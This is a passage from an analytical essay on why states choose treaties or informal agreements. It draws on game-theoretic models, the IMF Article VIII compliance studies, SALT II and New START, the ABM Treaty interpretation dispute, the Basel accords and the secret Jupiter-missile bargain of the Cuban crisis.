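3. A harmony type that picks the wrong partner will be the victim of repeated cheating. In the model it carries on cooperating anyway, because it still prefers one-sided cooperation to none.
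4. It could avoid this by asking the partner to prove its good faith at some cost. An informal agreement offers no way to do so, because it involves no ratification fight and no binding commitment.

The states best suited to informal agreements therefore cannot reliably identify each other. A treaty can solve this problem. If the burden of joining is set at the right level, countries that would find cooperation very burdensome stay out. Every harmony type joins, as do some mild PD types, which comply because they would otherwise face retaliation.

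Verdier argues that informal agreements can work without this screening if a state can drop a cheating partner and try another. The state then does not need to know in advance whom it is dealing with, and a mild PD type may behave well to avoid losing the relationship. Verdier compares this to an unmarried couple, either of whom can leave. The theory implies that great powers should use informal security agreements more freely when they are not locked into rival blocs. Verdier finds this pattern in the Concert of Europe, the loose system of consultation among the great powers after Napoleon's defeat, and after the Cold War.

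Being able to switch partners does little to help two rivals that mainly threaten each other. The United States, for example, could not have substituted another country for the Soviet Union in an agreement to limit missiles. However, the dilemma is less severe for such rivals than Verdier's model implies, because the model by definition rules out retaliation under an informal agreement, and Schelling's tacit restraint depends entirely on retaliation. Verdier's argument is strongest where a state cannot easily detect cheating or respond to it.

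The model also weakens the claim that an uncertain future favors informality. When a vague clause leads both countries to claim the same right, parties to a treaty punish each other, but parties to an informal agreement do not. In Verdier's simulation, countries therefore do better with an informal agreement than with a treaty that has no third party to settle disputes, but only if neither side cheats. When the terms are very vague, they do better still with a treaty that provides for a third party, at least before counting the cost of setting one up.

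### Tying successors and officials

Ratification can win defenders for a treaty at home and commit people who had no part in negotiating it. Under the US Constitution, a ratified treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, although American courts apply only some treaties directly.

How firmly a binding agreement ties a successor government depends on domestic law. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues that an executive agreement backed by Congress commits the United States more reliably than a Senate treaty, because it is more likely to be enforced and can be harder for one branch of government to undo alone. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Russia received the six months' notice that the treaty required, but the treaty gave it no power to block the withdrawal.

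### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

All these arguments assume that states behave differently once they have a legal obligation. The best-known test of this concerns payments between countries. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which obliges them to let people and companies obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, and a government short of foreign currency may be strongly tempted to restrict payments.

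Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared IMF members that had accepted Article VIII with members that had not, using about 20 years of data on each of 133 countries. The analysis controlled for economic growth, trade shocks, reserves and other economic conditions. One year after a country's last restrictions, the estimated probability that it would impose restrictions again was 87 percent if it had not accepted Article VIII and 69 percent if it had. The gap was widest after two years, at about 27 percentage points, and had practically disappeared by the sixth year.

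Simmons attributes this to reputation, since a government that has just lifted restrictions needs to convince investors it will not bring them back. Two other results support that explanation. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to restrict payments, which suggests the IMF was not using its loans to enforce the rule. Countries bound by Article VIII were also much more likely to break it when others in their region did, perhaps because investors learn little about a government from a breach its neighbors are also committing.

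Von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the countries that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway, so their later compliance may not be an effect of the treaty. Among countries that eventually accepted the IMF's Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encourages a member to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions.

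Some of the reasons for signing, such as a leader's belief in open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated together which countries signed, which signatories imposed restrictions, and which nonsignatories did, allowing unmeasured influences on signing to affect restrictions as well. The estimated effect of the treaty fell to 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost to zero after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening out governments that do not intend to comply.

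This finding poses a problem for the reputation view but fits the signaling argument fairly well. If joining is difficult enough to deter insincere governments, investors can learn something from a signature even when signing changes no government's conduct.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can do both. A sincere government may face a crisis it did not foresee, and it will try harder to comply because it has staked its reputation. They also argued that von Stein's estimates were unreliable because the model included a variable marking the years after a country had signed, which almost perfectly predicted which countries were signatories. When they reran the model without its correction for selection, the effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between the two studies must therefore have come from other choices, such as how each accounted for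 the time since a country's last restrictions.

They then tried a different comparison, looking for similar countries that had not signed to match with 66 that had. They matched each pair exactly on how often the countries had restricted payments in the previous four years, and as closely as possible on other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be very large or fairly small.

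Article VIII probably restrained some governments in the first years after they opened up, although matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences. But these studies compare governments that accepted a legal duty with governments that had made no such promise, so they cannot show whether a nonbinding declaration with the same publicity and regular IMF reviews would have worked as well. Investors also watch currency restrictions closely and can move their money at once, and few other agreements have such effective outside enforcement.

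Survey experiments in the United States suggest that candidates who play down nonbinding climate pledges may lose support (Casler 2024). Emissions targets give voters a simple benchmark for judging whether politicians are keeping a pledge, even if no law requires them to. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021) argues that nonbinding norms, including UN recommendations, can shift public opinion and lead voters to expect new policies from their leaders.

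If so, part of the effect that Simmons and Hopkins attribute to law may come from making any clear public promise. Voters may object to a broken pledge because they wanted the policy or because they dislike their country differing from others, and either reason can apply without a treaty. But voters can punish a government only for breaking promises they know about, so this mechanism doesn't help enforce private assurances between leaders.

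### Shallow treaties and missing penalties

States generally comply with their treaties, and some scholars have concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, dispute this conclusion with an analogy to school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music budgets attends 15 concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and 15 in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras have switched to easier music.

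States can choose shallow treaties because they are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries with initial tariffs of 100 percent to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as cuts deepen.

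Their main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each closer to 36,000. Japan often broke the rules, frequently in secret. The treaty's binding form did little to restrain governments that saw an advantage in breaking it and expected no serious response.

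Downs and colleagues argue for enforcement rather than for binding form. They accept that retaliation by individual states may work better than a formal system of sanctions. Binding form could even make agreements shallower, if Raustiala is right that governments demand weaker terms when a text will bind them.

Many treaties in fact say nothing about punishment. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series and found formal punishment provisions in only a third:

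| Subject | Agreements in sample | With formal punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Most of the other 157 agreements probably had little need for punishment provisions. Koremenos built a statistical model to predict which agreements would include them, based on the problem each was meant to solve. A strong incentive to cheat raised the probability by 30 percentage points on average, and a government's difficulty in committing itself to a future policy raised it by 42 points. The model predicted a punishment provision in only 14 of the agreements that lacked one, and these are the treaties most likely to leave punishment to an unwritten understanding.

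One of the 14 is the convention against financing terrorism. Its text does not mention the UN Security Council, but the Council later adopted a resolution that effectively enforces it. Koremenos also cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains no formal punishment provisions even though a state could gain a great deal by secretly building a bomb. The published version of *What's left out and why?* finds that the likely cases of informal enforcement tend to involve countries with different kinds of government and unequal military power. This may be because members want to be free to treat a friend's violation more gently than a rival's.

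Leaving out punishment may also help states cooperate. Scott and Stephan argue that coercion by outsiders and enforcement by the parties themselves can work against each other in "a far from trivial number" of international agreements. Two governments that value their relationship may overlook a minor lapse or settle it quietly. If a court can step in, each may do only what the court would require and stop offering the goodwill that kept the agreement going. Scott and Stephan therefore think domestic courts are generally right not to enforce an international agreement unless its drafters clearly wanted them to.

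Governments may not respond to sanctions as individuals do. Even if Scott and Stephan are right, their argument is against coercive enforcement, not against treaties. States can make a binding promise without involving courts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms treaties.

### SALT II and New START

SALT II is a useful test of whether binding form changes conduct because, as Guzman and Meyer recount, the superpowers voluntarily followed its rules for several years although it never entered into force. Jimmy Carter signed the treaty in June 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not seek ratification either. Yet in 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine to stay within a SALT II limit as it added a new one.

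The two governments argued about violations much as they would have under a treaty in force. *Why are some international agreements informal?* quotes a 1984 message in which Reagan accused the Soviets of violating both "legal obligations and political commitments". In June 1985 Reagan complained that the Soviets were testing a second new type of intercontinental missile, which SALT II prohibited. The Soviets denied the charges and made their own. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine the size of American forces, and that November the United States exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles. The Soviets said they would stay within the limits for the time being.

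This is good evidence that a limit can hold without ratification, but SALT II was easy to keep because its limits largely matched what each side already planned to build. Downs and colleagues cite estimates that it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent between signing and 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent.

The two governments also had a text negotiated as a treaty, with definitions and counting rules. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no such text, which left far more room for dispute about what each side had promised. SALT II is therefore better evidence that states can do without ratification than that they can do without treaty negotiations. Ratification might not have kept it in force for long, because either country could have withdrawn on six months' notice.

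New START is an opposite case, in which one party stopped carrying out much of a binding treaty while it was still in force. The treaty took effect in February 2011, gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, but Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits.

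New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not formally accept. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

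Russia was offering the same kind of conditional restraint that Reagan had offered over SALT II, but compliance with New START's main limit is harder to check. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. The treaty gave inspectors the right to check, but inspections did not continue after 2020 even though the treaty was binding. A promise to respect the old limits does not restore those inspections.

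## Speed and flexibility: whether treaties are too slow and too rigid

Judging by Cold War negotiations, replacing New START with the better treaty that Trump called for could take years. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency under Reagan, complained in the 1980s about how slowly governments reached formal agreements. *Why are some international agreements informal?* cites his figures for how long negotiations took. These appear below, beside the time each agreement then took to enter into force.

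| Agreement | Time to negotiate | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 8 years | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | More than 3 years | 20 months |
| SALT I (1972) | More than 2 years | 4 months |
| SALT II (1979) | 7 years | Never |

These figures look like a strong argument for informal agreements, but informality would have avoided only part of the delay.

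### Where the time goes

Two governments that want a serious agreement, formal or informal, have to settle what each will give up, how to define it and how to check it. A treaty also requires legal drafting and ratification. Negotiators spent most of the eight years before the test ban treaty trying to settle the terms, above all arguing over inspections for underground tests. Once they left underground tests out, they finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. An informal ban on all tests would have run into the same argument, as the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 did.

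Treaties can be quick when there is little to argue about. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and by September 26 governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It took effect a month later for the first few countries to accept it. Bush and Putin signed their nuclear treaty in May 2002, about six months after Bush announced his planned cuts. The treaty was very short and had no verification measures of its own. Negotiators can save time by leaving the difficult parts out of a treaty, just as they can with a communiqué.

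Informal agreements can also be slow. The nonbinding nuclear deal with Iran took about 20 months to negotiate after an interim agreement in November 2013, while the New START treaty took about a year from the first talks to signature.

Informal agreements clearly save time once negotiations end. The 2002 treaty took another year to enter into force, twice as long as the negotiations had taken, and New START took ten months. States can sometimes avoid the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before ratification, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for almost half a century. But a government can usually do this only as far as its existing laws allow.

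Informality may also shorten bargaining, as Abbott and Snidal expect, but we cannot tell from Adelman's figures by how much. Gorbachev took eight days to reply to Bush in 1991, which was exceptionally fast, but neither leader was trying to settle counting rules or inspections.

### How treaties allow for change

Treaties are less rigid than the case for informality implies. As Lipson accepts, the parties can give a treaty a short life or include a withdrawal clause or an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations. They can also put technical details in an annex and agree that it can be amended without each country ratifying the change.

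Most treaties have a withdrawal clause, an escape clause or an end date. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70 percent of a sample of 234 agreements had withdrawal clauses and 19 percent had escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had none of the three features. In the same sample, just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones had end dates.

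Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a promise easier to believe, because a state that cannot predict its interests in 20 years may be able to predict them for five. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. They could all accept quotas that would soon expire. Governments changed the division in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over the period.

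The experience of coffee exporters counts against Lipson's use of OPEC as an example. They also had to divide up a market with unpredictable prices, and they did it by treaty for more than 20 years, so an uncertain market does not by itself rule out a treaty. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that states were more likely to set an end date when uncertainty was high, which is consistent with their using end dates as insurance.

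Withdrawal clauses usually require notice. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 142 agreements, 86 of which had such a clause. The usual notice period was twelve or six months, according to Helfer in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Most of the 86 required more than four months, the period that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends for an AI agreement and places at the 28th percentile. Notice periods vary widely among arms treaties. New START required three months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years, so Japan, which gave notice under the naval treaty in December 1934, remained bound by its limits until the end of 1936.

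In the earlier game, a state that abandons mutual restraint without warning gets 5 for one period and 1 in every later period. If it must give one period's notice and keeps to the rules meanwhile, it gets 3 and then 1. Notice removes the gain from surprise but still lets the state leave if its interests have really changed. This fits Koremenos and Nau's finding, which Helfer reports, that notice periods tend to be longer where states have a strong incentive to cheat.

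States use withdrawal clauses sparingly. Between 1945 and 2004, they withdrew 1,546 times from multilateral treaties registered with the UN, but Helfer found that these withdrawals involved only 191 of 5,416 treaties.

A treaty without an exit clause can be rigid. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes how North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not, partly because the Covenant lacked the exit clauses found in related treaties from the same period.

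Escape clauses are harder to design, because a government can invoke one just to avoid an obligation it dislikes. GATT let a country restrict imports temporarily if an unforeseen surge was seriously injuring its producers. The country was supposed to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation became rare. The World Trade Organization relied more on conditions that a government must prove it has met. Trading partners can challenge that claim before a tribunal, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. In this case, making the escape clause work better required delegating more authority to a tribunal, which states often want to avoid.

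Amendable annexes work well for changes that drafters can foresee. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can make decisions that bind every party to tighter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and they have done so repeatedly. But adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### The Basel accords

Banking supervisors have revised their international rules for decades without a treaty. The Basel Committee was founded at the end of 1974, after several bank failures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital here means mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

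The 1988 accord dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In 1996 the committee added a requirement covering losses from trading in bonds, shares, currencies and commodities, and for the first time let banks measure some of their risks with their own statistical models. In June 1999 it proposed a complete replacement, Basel II. The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed serious weaknesses in the rules, and the committee presented Basel III in 2010. It finished further reforms in 2017.

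Getting four such changes through the parliaments of a dozen or more countries would have been very hard. A treaty might have kept the 1988 formula in force long after bankers had found ways around it. But revision was not always quick. *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, dates the final text of Basel II to June 2004, five years after the proposal. Supervisors still had to bargain over the substance, even though nobody had to ratify the result.

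The committee also could not put its rules into effect itself, so informality moved much of the delay from before the agreement to after it. Each country had to write the rules into its own law or regulations, and governments could delay or weaken them in the process. Many countries had still not fully carried out the 2017 reforms years later. The committee reviews whether national rules match its standards and identifies important gaps, but the BIS reports that assessments of the revised rules for weighting assets by risk began only in 2025.

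In principle, a treaty could have let supervisors revise the standards just as freely, much as the Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten limits. But legislatures would first have had to delegate that power, and regulators had their own reasons for not asking them to. The Basel record is therefore strong evidence that specialists need to be able to revise technical rules, but weaker evidence that those rules must be nonbinding.

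### The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles. Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

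The treaty's drafters had thought about new technology. Agreed Statement D, one of a set they added, covered future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, it required the two countries to discuss specific limits on such systems in a joint commission.

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defenses, some of them in space. On October 6, 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. The next day Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, pointed out in a memorandum to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that the administration had until then told Congress and U.S. allies that Article V covered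 these systems too.

The disagreement was about how Article V and Agreed Statement D fit together. On the narrow reading, the word "currently" meant that interceptors, launchers and radars were only the components in use at the time, so Article V also banned testing a laser in space. On the broad reading, those three items defined an ABM system, so lasers fell outside Article V and were covered only by Agreed Statement D, which restricted deployment but not testing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper with the same title as Nitze's memorandum, defended the broad reading by arguing that Agreed Statement D would otherwise have been superfluous. Defenders of the narrow reading could answer that it still stopped either side from deploying lasers at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some defenses.

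Better definitions might have helped. In the State Department's 1987 *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, another of the treaty's negotiators, agreed that the real question was what counted as a component. Nitze and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed having the two governments list the new technologies and set a performance threshold for each, above which a device would count. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, at three million watt-square meters (the transmitter's average power multiplied by the antenna's area).

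The two sides set up a working group on permitted activities in January 1987. It had achieved nothing by the time the Federation of American Scientists wrote about it, when Washington was still officially committed to the broad reading. The treaty had a procedure for adapting to new technology, but the governments disagreed about whether to restrict that technology, and an informal agreement would not have settled the disagreement.

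The precise text did have an effect. Within days of McFarlane's statement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the administration considered the broad reading justified but would conduct its program within the narrow one. In 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that went further. Senators and allies could point to specific words and to what earlier officials had told them the words meant. They would have had much less to cite if Nixon and Brezhnev had only announced in a communiqué that they would limit missile defenses.

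Ratification became the greater obstacle in the 1990s, when both countries wanted to clarify that the ABM Treaty left them free to build defenses against shorter-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* sets out the rule they agreed on in 1997. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second would be exempt, as long as neither country tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers. For faster interceptors, each country would still judge for itself whether a system complied. Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, where many members opposed the treaty itself, and they never took effect. He could not easily have updated the treaty informally either, because under a 1994 law no substantive change to it would bind the United States unless it went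 through the treaty process.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* argued that the treaty was out of date because it had unlimited duration and was not regularly renegotiated. It proposed that the treaty expire at the end of 1999 unless both sides agreed otherwise. The treaty did require a review every five years, but neither side had to agree to any changes. An expiry date would have forced a decision, but not necessarily a new agreement, since New START ended without one.

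### The price of easy revision

Informal agreements have an advantage over even a well-drafted treaty when the parties need a change that the drafters could not describe in advance and that a legislature would be slow or unwilling to approve. A good example is the 1997 missile defense thresholds, which both governments wanted. Informal agreements also help when the rules need frequent revision and lawmakers will not delegate the job to specialists. If the parties expect only prices or quantities to change, a short treaty or an adjustable annex is usually enough.

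But a government can use the same freedom to leave an agreement. Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. Parties could not give notice until the treaty had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took another year. The United States remained a party until November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election, and was out for only 107 days before Joe Biden's decision to rejoin took effect. In May 2018, Trump ended American participation in the nonbinding Iran deal the same day he announced the decision. Iran was still complying with its nuclear limits, according to international inspectors, and had no notice period in which to negotiate or wait for a new president. Negotiators could have included a notice period in the deal, but Trump would have had no legal duty to observe it.

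## Secrecy: hiding the bargain from the public and capabilities from the rival

Governments can keep an informal agreement secret, which is hard to do with a treaty that needs a vote in the legislature. Secrecy can mean either hiding a deal from voters and allies or hiding weapons from the other party to the deal. In 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev concealed part of their bargain from nearly everyone else, but each could easily see whether the other had kept it. When a government turns away arms inspectors, its partner cannot be sure whether it is keeping the deal.

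### The Cuban missile settlement

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On October 26 Khrushchev implied in a letter that he would remove the missiles if Washington promised not to invade the island. The next morning he demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. That day Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and pressure on Kennedy to attack was growing.

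Kennedy answered with a formal letter accepting the terms of October 26. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reported that the president was willing to withdraw the Jupiters too, but that the withdrawal would take four to five months and the president could say nothing about it in public. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and announcing their removal now "would seriously tear apart NATO".

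On October 28 Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's order to dismantle the missiles in Cuba and ship them home. Kennedy welcomed the decision as "statesmanlike", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. As far as the public knew, the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba.

Khrushchev tried to get the rest in writing by sending President Kennedy a private letter that mentioned the Turkish missiles. On October 30, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Ambassador Dobrynin. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but refused to exchange even the most confidential letters about it, because one might surface years later and ruin his political career. He could offer only his word as a guarantee, and added that the president had already kept one oral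 promise to Khrushchev, to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he reasoned that refusing to do so would only weaken the assurance.

The United States began dismantling the Jupiter missiles in Turkey on April 15, 1963, and took down the last one on April 24, four weeks later than the longer of Robert Kennedy's two estimates. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Washington's efforts to disguise the reason. Washington also removed the Jupiters in Italy, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed, so that the Turkish withdrawal would attract less notice. It presented the change as modernization, with missile submarines in the Mediterranean taking over the Jupiters' role. Turkey's generals were reluctant, so the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent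 a submarine to the port of Izmir. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the official in charge of the removal not to ask why he had been given the job.

### Was it a trade?

For decades American officials denied that they had agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba in 1962. The National Security Archive has compared their accounts. In Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969, he tells the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there can be no quid pro quo, but that the president ordered the missiles in Turkey removed some time ago and they will soon be gone. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that this message was only information. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, called it a unilateral assurance that would lapse if Moscow ever mentioned it. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited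 the memoir, admitted that he had cut the relevant passages and said that Robert Kennedy's diary "was very explicit that this was part of the deal".

Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found no order from Kennedy to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey before the crisis. Such an order would have meant that the United States gave up nothing by promising to remove them. Kennedy's administration had installed the 15 missiles, probably in late 1961, to honor an agreement that Dwight Eisenhower had made with Turkey, and they became operational only around July 1962. In August Kennedy asked the Defense Department for options for removing them. Bernstein, who wrote before Dobrynin's cables became available, concluded that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise" during the crisis.

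The cables and Sorensen's admission leave little doubt that both governments treated the Jupiters as part of the settlement. It is less clear how much the missiles mattered. They took hours to fire and a sniper's bullet could disable one, and Khrushchev later called the pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were obsolete. Still, the historian Philip Nash regards the swap as the first arms-race agreement under which both sides dismantled working nuclear delivery systems. The documents Bernstein examined do not show whether Kennedy would have made the trade openly if Khrushchev had insisted.

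### Why some concessions have to be secret

The United States could have given up 15 obsolete missiles with little military harm, but doing so publicly under threat would have been very damaging politically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president values a settlement at 10, the loss of the missiles at −2, and public humiliation and damage to the alliance at −12. An open trade is worth 10 − 2 − 12 = −4, so the president refuses it. A secret trade with a one in four chance of leaking is worth 10 − 2 − 0.25 × 12 = 5, so the president accepts it.

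Shuhei Kurizaki applied similar reasoning to threats in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In Kurizaki's model, a private threat can work as well as a public one. Many scholars think leaders should threaten in public because a threat is more believable when voters will punish the leader for backing down. A private threat is less believable, but its target, who also has voters, can give in without humiliation. The main example is Theodore Roosevelt's private pressure on Britain over the Alaska boundary. The Cuban crisis fits the argument only partly, because Khrushchev had to retreat publicly, while Kennedy could concede in private.

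Rivals can also keep a secret together without agreeing to. The political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea in the early 1950s. American leaders found out but said nothing, because publicity might have forced them to widen the war. Carson calls this tacit collusion. Like the tacit restraint Schelling described, it depends on each side's conduct and lasts only while both governments prefer to keep the war limited.

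A private promise is still useful only if the other side believes it. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023), a master's thesis on the Cuban missile crisis, finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev gave weight to each other's private messages although each knew the other might be bluffing. Ten years later, Richard Nixon told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to rely on Nixon's messages in their private channel, whatever anyone else told him.

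### What the secret cost

Secrecy removed the public penalty for a breach. If Kennedy had left the missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev could have given his account of the deal, but without a document Kennedy could have denied it. The letter that Robert Kennedy returned would have worked rather like one of Schelling's hostages. It would have been useful to Moscow because it could hurt him, which is also why he did not want it in American files.

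The promise also depended on the few people who knew of it. Bundy put their number at nine, though Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that only two or three knew besides himself and the president. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among the nine. President Kennedy was assassinated seven months after the last Jupiter was removed. If the removal had been due in 1964, Johnson would have inherited a promise he might never have heard of.

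Those who knew about the deal had to lie to keep it secret. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports that Kennedy misled three former presidents about how the crisis had ended. He also secretly edited a magazine article that attacked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, for wanting to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Even so, İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of the deal in 1963.

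In the popular American account, Khrushchev "blinked", and Kennedy cleverly accepted the milder of Khrushchev's two letters and ignored the other. The History News Network argues from Kennedy's secret recordings that officials invented the story of the two letters to hide the agreement on Turkey. For more than 25 years, anyone who studied the crisis for guidance on dealing with Moscow was likely to overrate threats and underrate compromise.

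The arrangement survived all this because it required only one visible act, which involved little sacrifice and was due within a few months. A secret promise of restraint lasting decades would be much more fragile.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms control is rare, which is puzzling because a state that is not building weapons can prove it by letting its rival inspect, and both would save money if neither built any. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that if inspections did no harm, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would detect its rival's cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal.

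An inspection to check that a military base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it learned by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose a state will cheat unless its chance of being caught is at least 70 percent. If inspections become too dangerous once that chance exceeds 80 percent, the two sides could agree on a scheme that keeps it between 70 and 80 percent. If inspections become too dangerous above 50 percent, no scheme meets both requirements. The only possible agreement is then what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites.

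Weapons inspections in Iraq risked exposing how Saddam Hussein was protected. He had suspended his programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To verify the suspension, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programs. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and invaded in 2003.

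Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Limits on battleships, by contrast, needed no inspectors, because the ships were enormous and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could count them. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the navies accepted that risk because they would notice a large excess.

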